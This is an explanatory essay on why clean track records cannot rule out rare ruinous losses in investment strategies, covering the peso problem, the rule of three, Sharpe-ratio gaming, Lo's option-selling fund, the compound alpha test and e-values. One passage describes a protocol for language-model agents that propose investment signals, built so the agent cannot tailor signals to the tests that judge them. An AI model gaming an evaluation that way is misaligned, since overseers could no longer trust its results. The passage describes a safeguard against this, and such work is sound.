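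The bias grows with the standard deviation, and it reverses if learners take more samples after a bad start than after a good one. Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, are right on average. But in Denrell's model with bell-shaped payoffs, most still end up with a belief below the average they started from.

Both biases work against a gamble with a rare gain, but they conflict when the gamble has a rare loss. Small samples make the gamble look good until the loss occurs, and the hot stove effect then drives people away from it. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) tested this with 42 students in Kyoto, who made 400 choices per problem between two unlabelled buttons and saw only the payoff from the button they clicked.

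Fujikawa's students chose a 10% chance of 32 points over a sure 3 points only 22% of the time. They chose an 80% chance of 4 points, where the rare outcome is getting nothing, over a sure 3 points 48% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev with the same payoffs, the figure was 63%. Three of Fujikawa's students chose that gamble exactly once in 400 rounds, and two never did. The evidence that experience discourages people from gambling on rare gains is therefore fairly consistent, while the evidence on rare losses is mixed.

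People in these experiments could carry on after a loss, which is impossible after ruin. Suppose someone puts all her money into either the ruin strategy or the jackpot strategy above, and switches to a safe 5% return as soon as her average falls below that. If she tries the jackpot strategy, she has a 99% chance of switching after the first year. If she tries the ruin strategy, she has an 82% chance of still holding it after 20 years and an 18% chance of having lost everything. The hot stove effect would keep her away from the ruin strategy only after the first loss, when she has nothing left to invest.

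Given enough time, competition may remove such strategies better than individual learning does. Jaspersen and Peter (2017), in *Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk*, simulated both processes in a population of agents. In the long run, learning from experience produced a weak preference for downside risk, meaning risk concentrated in bad outcomes, while competitive selection produced a strong aversion to it. Repeated selection and copying had the opposite effect in the earlier pool, filling it with ruin-prone strategies. One likely reason is that the pool's chooser judged every new copy on a fresh five-year record, too short for most of the ruinous losses to appear.

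## How long must a clean record be before it rules out ruin?

If five years are too few for the ruinous losses to appear, a longer record is needed. The length required depends on how rare the losses are and how many candidates compete, and it is often longer than anyone can wait. Someone who picks only the top performers can even make a worse choice with 20 years of results than with five.

### The peso problem

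From 1954 Mexico kept the peso at a fixed rate to the dollar. Peso deposits still paid more interest than dollar deposits, and the *forward rate*, the price agreed today for pesos delivered later, stayed below the fixed rate. Anyone who converted dollars into pesos, earned the higher interest and converted back made a profit year after year. An economist testing forward rates on data from those years would have concluded that they were consistently too low. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell by 46%.

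Suppose peso deposits paid 4 percentage points more than dollar deposits. A 9% chance each year of a 46% fall in the peso costs about 4 points a year on average, so the extra interest would only have compensated depositors for that risk. According to the encyclopedia article *Peso problem*, Kenneth Rogoff first discussed the puzzle empirically in his doctoral work in 1977, and William Krasker was the first to address it in the academic literature, in 1980. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) uses "peso problem" more broadly, for any case where markets look flawed, even if they are not, because prices allow for an extreme outcome.

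Sellers of put options on shares are in much the same position as the peso depositors. The seller collects a premium for giving the buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, and pays out if the market falls far enough. In *Understanding Index Option Returns*, Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2007) studied one-month puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over 215 months from August 1987 to June 2005. Buyers of puts that paid out only if the index fell by more than 6% lost 57% of their money per month on average, which was the sellers' gain. By a standard significance test, such an average would almost never arise by chance, and earlier researchers had concluded that the options were overpriced.

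Broadie and colleagues thought this test unsuitable. It compares the average return with zero, but a put is a leveraged bet against the market, so its buyers should expect to lose money if shares tend to rise. It also relies on the bell curve, but puts of this kind usually expire worthless and occasionally return many times their price. They instead fitted standard models to past index values, without using option prices. They then simulated many 215-month histories in which put sellers received no extra reward for the risk of jumps or changing volatility. In the Black-Scholes model, which keeps volatility constant, 8% of the simulated histories had average put returns as low as the real one, compared with 24% in a model with varying volatility.

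Almost 18 years of data, including the crash of October 1987, were therefore not enough to distinguish the sellers' large profits on these puts from luck. The data are also compatible with some overpricing, so they don't prove that the puts were fairly priced. A few months have a large effect on the average. Starting the sample in January 1988 removes only five months but raises the buyers' average monthly loss from 57% to 65%.

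The returns from selling a put together with a call, an option that pays out if the market rises, were harder to explain. Sellers earned about 16% a month when both options had strike prices at the current index level. Broadie and colleagues found that one thing that could explain these returns was a peso problem, in which option prices reflected the risk of worse jumps than the sample contained.

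### The rule of three

The largest yearly risk *p* that still gives a strategy at least a 5% chance of *n* clean years is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small risks ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without the complication, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3%.

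Ruling out Strategy B's 5% yearly risk in this way takes about 58 clean years. Five clean years give an upper bound of 45% on the yearly risk (from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few years), and 20 give 14%. The peso's 22 years at a fixed rate give 13%, so that record could not have ruled out the 9% risk that would have made the example's interest fair.

The bound means that any higher risk would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that the true risk has a 95% chance of being lower. Giving a probability for the risk itself requires a *prior*, a judgement made before seeing the record, and a clean record contains so little information that the prior matters a great deal. After five clean years, a prior that treats every level of risk as equally likely gives an estimated yearly risk of 14%. Another standard "neutral" prior, named after the statistician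 Harold Jeffreys, gives 8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that neutral priors can conflict in this way and recommends a prior based on all the available information, which for a fund could include how often similar funds have failed.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that cautious bounds also become too cautious when combined. If ten funds have 58 clean years each, the bound on each fund's chance of failing next year is 5%, and adding these gives a bound of 50% on the chance that at least one fails. But if the funds are independent and equally risky, their 580 clean years together lower that bound to only about 5%.

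Road testing uses the same arithmetic with miles instead of years. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

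If deaths do occur, estimating a rate of this size to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock were more hopeful about injuries, which are about 70 times as frequent as deaths. They thought a few million miles could be enough.

Cars can collect miles in parallel, but one clean year from each of 58 funds provides as much evidence as 58 clean years only if the funds fail independently. Otherwise, they may all have clean records because there was no financial crisis that year.

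### Longer records in the pool of 1,000

The rule of three applies to one strategy chosen in advance. The earlier pool shows how longer records affect a choice among many. It contains 900 safe strategies, which average 5% a year, and 100 ruin-prone ones, which earn 8% in ordinary years.

| Length of record | Ruin-prone strategies still intact | Ruin-prone share above 5% | Ruin-prone share above 8% | Chance that the best record is ruin-prone |
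|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 77 | 14% | 48% | 94% |
| 20 years | 36 | 7% | 98% | over 99% |
| 50 years | 8 | 2% | nearly 100% | over 99% |
| 100 years | 0.6 | 0.1% | nearly 100% | 45% |

With a bar of 8%, strategies chosen on 20-year records have a true mean of 2.6%, compared with 3.9% for those chosen on five-year records. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over the longer period, so a safe strategy's chance of averaging above 8% falls from 4.7% to 0.04%. On average, fewer than one of the 900 safe strategies clears the bar. By then, 64 of the 100 ruin-prone strategies have been ruined, but half of the other 36 still average above 8%.

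A safe strategy's chance of clearing a bar *g* points above its mean shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−*g*²*T*/2*σ*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single year's result, while a ruin-prone strategy's chance of surviving shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−*pT*). With the bar at 8%, each extra year therefore cuts the number of safe strategies that clear it by about a quarter, but the number of ruin-prone ones by only about 5%. In this pool, any bar above about 6.3% eventually removes safe strategies faster than ruin-prone ones, because *g*²/2*σ*² is then larger than *p*.

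After 100 years, there is about a 45% chance that at least one ruin-prone strategy is intact. If one is, it would almost certainly rank first, with an average close to 8%, while the luckiest of the 900 safe strategies would average about 6.3%.

How long would be enough? If *N* candidates are ruin-prone, the chance that at least one of them survives *T* years is at most about *N*e^(−*pT*). Setting this equal to a tolerated error *δ* gives

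*T* ≈ ln(*N*/*δ*)/*p*.

With 100 ruin-prone candidates, a yearly risk of 5% and a tolerated error of 5%, a clean record must be about 152 years long. Someone who doesn't know how many candidates are ruin-prone has to use the size of the whole pool, which raises the required length to about 198 years. With a single candidate, the formula becomes the rule of three, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. Having ten times as many candidates adds only 46 years, but a yearly risk one tenth as large makes the required record ten times as long. If a single event would ruin every ruin-prone strategy at once, about 58 years is enough for a pool of any size.

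Longer evaluation therefore helps someone who wants to discard the worst strategies and keep most of the pool, or who can wait for several times 1/*p*. It makes the choice worse for someone who keeps only the top performers and waits long enough to average out ordinary luck but not long enough for ruin to occur. Longer evaluation also corrects only measurement error, so a ruin-prone strategy with the highest true mean will still rank first.

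A long clean record takes far less time to collect in a simulator. About 600 clean episodes with fresh starting conditions would be enough to rule out a disastrous failure rate of one in 200 for a single policy. In a pool of 100 policies, each would need about 1,500. For much rarer failures, a targeted search is more practical than waiting for them to occur by chance.

### What no record can show

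A cleverer statistic cannot remove the need for long records. Imagine two strategies with identical ordinary years, one of which also has a chance *p* of ruin each year. As long as ruin does not occur, their records follow exactly the same distribution, so any test will flag both equally often. If a test wrongly flags the safe strategy with probability *α*, it flags the ruin-prone one with a probability of at most

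(1 − *p*)^*T* *α* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

The two probabilities therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*, the chance that ruin has already occurred. With a 5% yearly risk of ruin and five years of data, this is 23%. A test that wrongly flags 5% of safe strategies will catch at most 26% of ruin-prone ones, and most of those will already have collapsed. This limit applies to every test that uses only the returns, including Dean Foster and Peyton Young's compound alpha test, designed to catch managers who fake skill. A stricter test will also reject more safe strategies.

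*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves a more general result for losses that have no limit. Suppose a test of whether a strategy's mean is above zero gives a false positive at most 5% of the time whenever the mean is zero or less. Then it will also detect a positive mean at most 5% of the time, however many results it uses. Ignoring the data and answering "yes" at random 5% of the time would work just as well. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the equivalent result for confidence intervals, that no method valid for every distribution can give a finite interval for the mean.

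*Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) contains a short modern proof. It starts with a strategy that has a positive mean *μ* and adds a tiny probability *ε* of a loss of (1 − *ε*)*μ*/*ε*. This reduces the mean to zero, but a record of *n* results contains no such loss with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which approaches one as *ε* shrinks. For a strategy that earns 5% a year, a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing about 500 times the capital reduces the mean to zero, yet 99.8% of 20-year records would not contain that loss.

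Someone who invests without borrowing can lose at most 100% of the capital, not 500 times it, so valid tests of the mean become possible again. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) proves that one such test works for samples of any size. After *n* clean years at exactly 8%, this test gives a p-value of 1.08^(−*n*) for the hypothesis that the true mean is zero or less. It takes 39 years for the p-value to fall below 5%.

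A clean record must last 107 years to show that the true mean is above Strategy A's 5%. A ruin risk of 2.8% a year would reduce an 8% return to 5%, and a strategy with that risk has more than a 5% chance of producing any shorter clean record. No valid test at the 5% level could therefore exclude the risk with fewer years.

Standard tests give answers much sooner because they assume that the spread in the record is close to the true spread. Consider a gamble with a mean of zero that wins $1 with a probability of 99% and loses $99 otherwise. In 82% of samples of 20, it never loses. The measured spread is then zero, and a t-test, the usual test of a mean, treats the profit as certain. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, found a similar failure in a common test for comparing forecasts. If the losses from forecast errors have infinite variance,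 the test can give false alarms as often as 70% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Assumptions about the tail can help. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) assumes that the most extreme results follow a power law, in which larger losses become rarer at a steady rate. The largest losses seen so far then indicate how bad the unseen ones could be. This assumption is reasonable for a market where moderate falls are common and crashes are rare, but it would not work for Strategy B, which has no moderate losses to extrapolate from.

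### Minimum track record length

Investors often judge funds by the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a riskless investment, divided by the standard deviation. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out how long a record must be to show with a given confidence that a fund's true ratio is above some benchmark. Their *minimum track record length*, counted in observations, is

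1 + [1 − *γ*₃*SR* + (*γ*₄ − 1)*SR*²/4] × [*z*/(*SR* − *SR*₀)]².

Here *SR* is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, *SR*₀ the benchmark, *γ*₃ the skewness and *γ*₄ the kurtosis of the returns. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645. Negative skewness lengthens the required record because it makes the observed ratio less reliable.

In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns, a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.458, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. If its returns followed a bell curve, about 15 months of them would show that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero. With its actual skewness and kurtosis, showing this takes about 35 months, so the two-year record is too short.

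López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) have since revised the method in *Sharpe Ratio Inference* to also allow for correlation between successive months. According to skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a guide to software for the revised method, the new formula uses the benchmark ratio in the first bracket instead of the observed one. With a benchmark of zero, skewness and kurtosis drop out of the formula, and the same fund needs only 19.5 months, even with a correlation of 0.2 between successive months. With a benchmark of 0.1, it needs 39 months.

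Neither version corrects for picking the best of many funds. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) warns against confusing the minimum track record length with the minimum backtest length, a separate measure that accounts for the number of strategies tried. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced the deflated Sharpe ratio, which also adjusts for that number.

These formulas estimate skewness and kurtosis from the record, so they cannot account for a loss that has not happened. Suppose a riskless investment earns 3% a year. A typical clean record of a ruin-prone strategy from the pool has a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.36 and a skewness of zero, because it contains only ordinary months. The original formula requires 23 months of such returns for 95% confidence, and the strategy has a 91% chance of lasting that long. It then passes, although its true mean of 2.6% is below the riskless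 return. The skewness estimate becomes strongly negative only when the strategy fails, and by then the investor has lost everything. The correction is more useful for funds like the one in López de Prado's example, whose records already contain very bad months.

### When conditions change

All these lengths assume the risk stays the same throughout the record, but financial markets rarely stay the same for 58 years, let alone 152. In Broadie and colleagues' option data, buyers of puts that paid out after a 6% fall lost an average of 86% a month between January 1995 and September 2000. Over the next 29 months, as share prices fell, they gained an average of 67% a month.

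Suppose a strategy has a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin for 55 years, and heavier borrowing then raises it to 10% for the next five. The strategy has a 56% chance of surviving all 60 years. If it does, the rule of three would put its yearly risk below 5%, half the current risk. A strategy's own success can cause such a rise in risk, as in the market that Thurner and colleagues simulated.

Discarding old data avoids this error but leaves a shorter record. If only the last 20 years resemble the present, the upper bound on the annual probability of ruin is 14%, even for a strategy that has gone a century without failing.

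## Can a better statistic from the same record expose the tail?

Investors who worry about risk usually rank funds by the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean excess return over a riskless investment divided by the standard deviation. If a riskless investment earns 3% a year, Strategy B's true Sharpe ratio is slightly below zero, because its true mean is 2.6%. But in a clean record its standard deviation is zero, so the ratio is infinite. Rácz (2019) gives a similar example in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, in which a manager who sells an option and keeps everything else in riskless assets has an infinite Sharpe ratio if the option expires worthless.

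### How to raise a Sharpe ratio without skill

Longer records would correct B's ratio, but they would not fix another fault in the Sharpe ratio. The standard deviation counts large gains as risk along with large losses, so a manager can improve the ratio by giving up his best results. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues show this in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (2002) with imaginary analysts who always know which half of the firms in an industry will do better over the next year. The analysts buy those firms and bet against the rest. With American data from 1981 to 1999, they never have a losing year and typically earn about 64% a year. A fund that divides its money among them still has a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because some years are so much better than others.

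Goetzmann and colleagues then derive the payoff with the highest possible Sharpe ratio. Let *p* be the true probability of some state of the market and *q* its "risk-neutral" probability, which is the one implied by market prices. People pay extra for protection against crashes, so *q* is higher than *p* in bad states and lower in good ones. The best excess return in each state is

*m* + *γ*(1 − *q*/*p*),

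where *m* is the mean excess return and *γ* is a positive constant. In a boom *q*/*p* approaches zero, so the return can never exceed *m* + *γ*. In a crash *q*/*p* can become very large, and so can the loss. The ideal payoff therefore has a cut-off right tail and a fat left one.

A manager can get close to the maximum Sharpe ratio by selling two ordinary options. In one example, the index has an expected return of 15% a year, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, while riskless investments earn 5%. For each unit of the index he holds, the manager sells 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above today's level and 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below it. This raises the Sharpe ratio to 0.743, almost the maximum of 0.748, but a 37% fall in the index would leave the portfolio worthless. The example assumes bell-shaped log returns, under which a fall that large happens about once in 27,000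 years, so it barely affects the ratio. The risk is much greater if real markets have heavier tails.

Goetzmann and colleagues find that a manager whose average excess return so far is negative can maximize his Sharpe ratio for the whole period by borrowing heavily. This gives him a reason to add ruin risk after a bad start.

The increase from 0.631 to 0.743 is modest, and Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, doubt that managers can easily fool anyone this way. They calculate that if option prices follow the Black-Scholes model, a manager would need thousands of monthly results before the gain became statistically significant. The gain is much larger if options cost more than the index's actual volatility justifies, which they think explains why funds that held the S&P 500 and sold calls on it did so well.

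Goetzmann and colleagues' argument concerns the true Sharpe ratio and long records, not short records without a crash. They suspect that the peso problem is widespread wherever investors reward high Sharpe ratios. They describe a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, whose manager boasted in 1998 that it had the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. The fund appears to have sold puts, and the manager reportedly said that it would lose money only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

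### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, simulated a fund that needs no forecasting skill, using actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund, which he named Capital Decimation Partners, starts with $10 million and regularly sells S&P 500 put options that expire within three months and have strike prices about 7% below the index. Collateral rules for option sellers determine how many it can sell.

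| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $1 | $27.21 | $3.67 |

(Lo labels the last row as total returns of 2,721.3% and 367.1%, but his yearly returns show that these are final values as a percentage of the starting amount.)

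The record does contain warning signs. In August and September 1998 the fund lost about 32%, while the index lost 14%. But the fund then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. Because the largest gain was bigger than the largest loss, the skewness of the 96 monthly returns is slightly positive, at about 0.25. There is therefore no negative skew to correct for, and the minimum track record length for such returns is only about 14 months.

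Seeing the fund's positions might not help either. Lo describes a second fund that never sells an option. It buys more of a stock as the price falls and sells as the price rises, in proportions that reproduce the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put. To an investor who received weekly reports on 500 such stocks, the trades would look like ordinary bargain hunting.

Measures designed for large losses have the same difficulty if they rely on past returns. The best known is *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed in only a small share of periods, such as 5%. Lo calculates that estimating a yearly probability of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data. (CVaR, which averages the losses in the worst cases, is no better on a clean record, because the ruinous case is not there to average.)

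Correlations can also fail to reveal a shared risk of disaster. In another of Lo's examples, two funds are unrelated except for a common shock. The shock has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each period, and its variance is ten times that of the funds' ordinary results. The funds' measured correlation is below 0.01, but their correlation in periods when the shock occurs is about 0.9.

Splitting the data by market conditions can reveal more. Lo separately estimated how hedge fund indexes responded to rising and falling share prices between 1996 and 1999. Funds that invested in emerging-market shares gained only 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500, but lost 1.49% for each 1% fall. This method works for strategies that lose some money in moderate market falls, but not for Strategy B.

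### The manipulation-proof measure

In 2007 the four economists who had derived the best payoff for the Sharpe ratio published a measure that managers should not be able to game. Rácz lists its requirements. It must give each fund a single score that depends on percentage returns, not on the fund's size. Managers with no special information must not be able to raise their expected score by departing from the benchmark, while managers with useful information must be able to. The score must also be consistent with standard theories of market equilibrium. These requirements lead to

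*Θ* = ln{(1/*T*) Σ [(1 + *r*)/(1 + *f*)]^(1−*ρ*)} / [(1 − *ρ*)Δ*t*].

Here *r* is the fund's return in a period and *f* the riskless return, and the sum runs over all *T* periods, each Δ*t* years long. The parameter *ρ* measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, notes that the fund-rating company Morningstar uses a similar formula with *ρ* set to 3. The score is the certain excess return that the investor would find as attractive as the fund's returns.

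The formula penalizes large losses heavily if they are in the record. The milder version of B loses half its capital in a bad year. If its record contains one bad year in 20, its average return is slightly higher than A's, but with *ρ* = 3 and a riskless return of 3% it scores −3.7% a year, compared with 1.9% for A. A single year with a 100% loss makes the score minus infinity.

Smaller and more frequent losses have much less effect. Maillard calculated scores for distributions with different skewness. With *ρ* = 3 and a monthly standard deviation of 6%, one more unit of negative skewness raised the penalty for risk by only about 3%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points a year. The penalty grows with volatility, so negative skewness does little to lower the scores of funds that keep their measured volatility low.

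The measure's main weakness in detecting hidden ruin is that it uses returns from different periods in place of returns from all possible outcomes, so it gives no weight to an outcome that has not happened. In a clean record, B scores 4.7% and ranks above A, whatever the value of *ρ*. The protection against manipulation applies to the expected score, and B's expected score is terrible. But an investor has a 77% chance of seeing a clean record over five years, and therefore only the 4.7% score. Capital Decimation Partners also scores well, at about 33% a year compared with about 10% for the index, based on Lo's figures with *ρ* = 3 and a riskless return of 0.4% a month.

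Rácz also describes the *doubt ratio*, which Brown and colleagues derived from the measure in 2010 to find suspicious funds. It is roughly twice the mean excess return divided by the variance, plus one, so it is high for funds with good returns and very little variation. Among 1,710 hedge funds, they found 34 with ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical methods also flagged about 80% of those 34. The ratio helps detect managers who smooth their reported results, but a ruin-prone strategy can easily pass. The ratio is about 64 for a typical clean record of a ruin-prone strategy from the pool of 1,000, and about 20 for Capital Decimation Partners.

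### The compound alpha test

Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, start from how easily a manager without skill could have produced a given record. *Alpha* is the part of a fund's average return that remains after subtracting the riskless return and the effect of general market movements. Their compound alpha test has four steps:

1. Subtract the riskless return from the fund's return and the market's return in each period.
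2. Estimate the fund's *beta*, its average sensitivity to the market over the whole record, and subtract beta times the market's excess return.
3. Ensure that no period's loss can exceed 100%, if necessary by buying options as insurance, and deduct the cost.
4. Compound the remaining returns from a starting value of 1.

If the fund has no alpha, the expected final value is at most 1. Since the final value cannot be negative, Markov's inequality implies that it has a probability of at most *p* of reaching 1/*p*. A higher probability would by itself push the average above 1. The test therefore concludes that a fund has alpha, at significance level *p*, only if its final value is at least 1/*p*. At the usual 5% level, the value must grow twentyfold, which takes about 76 years for a fund that beats the market by 4% a year.

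A lower bar would let through too many managers without skill. Suppose a manager wants to multiply his fund's value by 20 over *T* periods. In each period he takes a fair gamble that multiplies the value by 20^(1/*T*) with probability 20^(−1/*T*) and otherwise loses everything. The fund's expected value stays the same, and he reaches his target with a probability of exactly 5%. Until a gamble fails, his record shows only steady growth.

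Foster and colleagues construct such a fund, the Piggyback Fund. It holds the S&P 500 and, every six months, takes an options position that multiplies its value by 1.02 with probability 1/1.02, or about 98%, and otherwise bankrupts it. The gamble is fair, so it adds nothing to the expected return. But on a record with no bankruptcy, a standard regression gives a *t*-statistic of 17.05 for the fund's alpha and a p-value below 0.00001, because the gains are regular and vary little. The compound alpha test gives a p-value of 0.14, which is not significant.

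A p-value of 0.14 means the fund's market-adjusted value has grown about sevenfold. At 2% every six months, this takes about 50 years, and the chance that the fund survives that long is also 14%. For a fund of this kind, the p-value is the probability of a clean record.

The Piggyback Fund's returns look odd on a graph, but a manager can easily hide the pattern. Foster and colleagues describe a version that gains about 0.33% a month, with some random variation, and has a matching monthly chance of bankruptcy, so it lasts about 25 years on average. For 25 years without a bankruptcy, a *t*-test gives a highly significant alpha of about 4% a year, while the compound test gives a p-value of 0.37.

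The two tests also give different results for Capital Decimation Partners. Lo's summary figures imply a beta of about 0.97 and a market-adjusted return of about 2.3% a month, with a *t*-statistic of about 4.8. But the market-adjusted value grows about eightfold over the 96 months, which gives a p-value of about 0.13 even before subtracting the cost of insurance.

The test cannot identify which funds have a hidden ruin tail, and it takes a very long time to identify safe ones. With a riskless return of 3%, Strategy B needs about 64 clean years to grow twentyfold relative to a riskless investment, and has a 4% chance of lasting that long. Strategy A needs 156 years. The test is useful only to an investor who is willing to conclude that neither record proves anything yet. An investor who ranks the two by compound value will still put B first for as long as it survives.

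### Leverage and the case of Berkshire Hathaway

The compound alpha test has much less *power*, the chance of recognizing real skill, than a *t*-test whose assumptions are correct. Suppose a skilled manager earns 4% a year more than a riskless investment, with a standard deviation of 10%, no connection to the market and no hidden tail. A *t*-test at the 5% level has an even chance of detecting the skill after about 17 years. Volatility reduces the fund's long-run growth to 3.5% a year, and at that rate the compound test needs about 86 years to have the same chance.

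Foster and colleagues recover much of the lost power by applying the test to a hypothetical leveraged version of the fund. Leverage cannot create alpha in a fund that has none, so the same threshold remains valid. For the skilled manager above, the best choice is to invest four times the available capital, which raises long-run growth to 8% a year and shortens the wait to about 37 years. For lognormal returns, the test at its best leverage is at most 31 percentage points less likely than the *t*-test to detect skill at the 5% level. The gap is at most 25 points at the 0.1% level and eventually disappears at even stricter levels.

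The tester does not know the best leverage in advance, and choosing it after seeing the results would invalidate the test. Foster and colleagues instead divide the starting money among several levels of leverage and average the final values. If each final value has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average.

They applied this to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, from November 1976 to December 2010. The ordinary *t*-test gives Berkshire a *t*-statistic of 3.92 and a p-value of 0.00005. Without leverage, its market-adjusted value grew 79-fold, giving a compound-test p-value of 0.013. Averaged over leverage of one to five times, and after insurance costs, it grew 1,057-fold, giving a p-value of 0.00095.

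That p-value would be impressive for a company chosen at random, but people study Berkshire because it did so well. Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen (2013) report in *Buffett's Alpha* that Berkshire's Sharpe ratio of 0.76 is higher than that of any other stock or mutual fund with a history of more than 30 years. Foster and colleagues treat Berkshire as the best of the 500 companies in the S&P 500 and apply the standard Bonferroni correction, multiplying the p-value by 500 to get 0.475. This is an upper limit on the chance that at least one of 500 companies without alpha would do as well. Berkshire's exceptional 34-year record is therefore not statistically significant once the test accounts for picking the company because of its performance.

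The leveraged test requires insurance against losses of more than 100%, which adds information that is not in the track record, because sellers of crash protection have a reason to charge for it even if no crash has happened yet. For Berkshire, the insurance cost little. Nobody would insure the Piggyback Fund's returns, so Foster and colleagues could not apply the leveraged version to it. This distinction is useful in practice, but it depends on a market for options on the asset, which secretive funds usually lack. Insurance sellers can also underestimate the risk.

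### Why the final value matters

An investor might prefer to base the test on the highest value a fund has reached, since a skilled manager could pass early and then have a bad year. Foster, Stine and Young proposed an earlier test of this kind in *A Martingale Test for Alpha*. It relies on the martingale maximal inequality. If the expected future value, given everything known so far, never exceeds the current value, the chance that the value *ever* reaches 1/*p* is at most *p*.

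Foster and colleagues later showed how a manager could fool the maximum-value test. Their example is a fund that holds twice its capital in the American stock market from January 1926 to June 1968, then bets against the market with the same leverage until December 2010. Its beta over the whole period is zero, so the adjustment for market movements removes nothing. By mid-1968 the fund has grown 226-fold, only because share prices rose. The test gives a p-value of 1/226, or 0.0044, for a fund with no alpha. The later bet against the market destroys the gains, so a test of the final value does not make this mistake.

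The trick works because the beta for 1926 to 1968 depends on trades made after 1968. It would not work against a test that compares the fund directly with the market, without correcting for beta. *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (Foster and Young, 2012) develops a test that assumes only that the excess returns of a manager without skill average zero, given what has happened so far. The test still allows for tail losses that have not occurred.

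### Testing by betting

Statisticians call a quantity like the compound value an *e-value*, which is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains it as a betting game. A statistician starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis, on terms that give no expected profit if it is true. The more money she makes, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis.

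A fund's own results can provide the bets. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) considers the hypothesis that, given what is known at the start of each month, a manager's expected profit is never above zero. Multiplying his monthly payoff ratios together (1.02 for a gain of 2%, 0.97 for a loss of 3%) gives a valid e-value for this hypothesis. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that useful p-values are hard to obtain here because managers change their strategies and all depend on the same market. The 2020 paper says that p-values often detect more when their assumptions are right, but recommends e-values when those assumptions are in doubt.

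*Propose, Don't Judge* applies this to language-model agents that search for signals to predict investment returns. *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) starts betting on a signal only after the agent has submitted it, so the agent cannot tailor it to the results that will judge it. The statistician can check the capital every day and accept the signal as soon as it reaches the bar. For a single signal with mean daily return *μ*, standard deviation *σ* and significance level *α*, this takes about

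2*σ*² ln(1/*α*)/*μ*² days.

At the 5% level, this is about a year and a half for a signal with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2, but 37 years for one with a ratio of 0.4, the same as the skilled manager's above. The actual threshold is higher because the system tests many signals.

Some researchers have recently tried to shorten the wait. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a bar of 1/*α* is often stricter than necessary when the record has a fixed maximum length. The statistician can use a lower bar if she can calculate how the capital would behave under the hypothesis of no skill. For a fund, that requires knowing the probability of losses that have never happened. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) notes that Markov's bound is exact only for an e-value that equals 1/*α* with probability *α* and is otherwise zero. The Piggyback Fund produces that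 pattern, so an investor who lowers the bar has to rule out such funds by assumption.

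## Does the way fund managers are paid encourage hidden ruin?

A fair gamble with a hidden ruin tail earns investors nothing on average, but a manager who takes it with their money can earn a lot. Hedge funds traditionally charge 2% of assets a year plus 20% of any gains, and the manager doesn't share the losses. Pay that rises with gains but doesn't fall equally with losses is called *convex pay*. It gives managers a reason to take on hidden ruin, although the risk of losing their own savings and future fees can deter them.

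### The performance fee as an option

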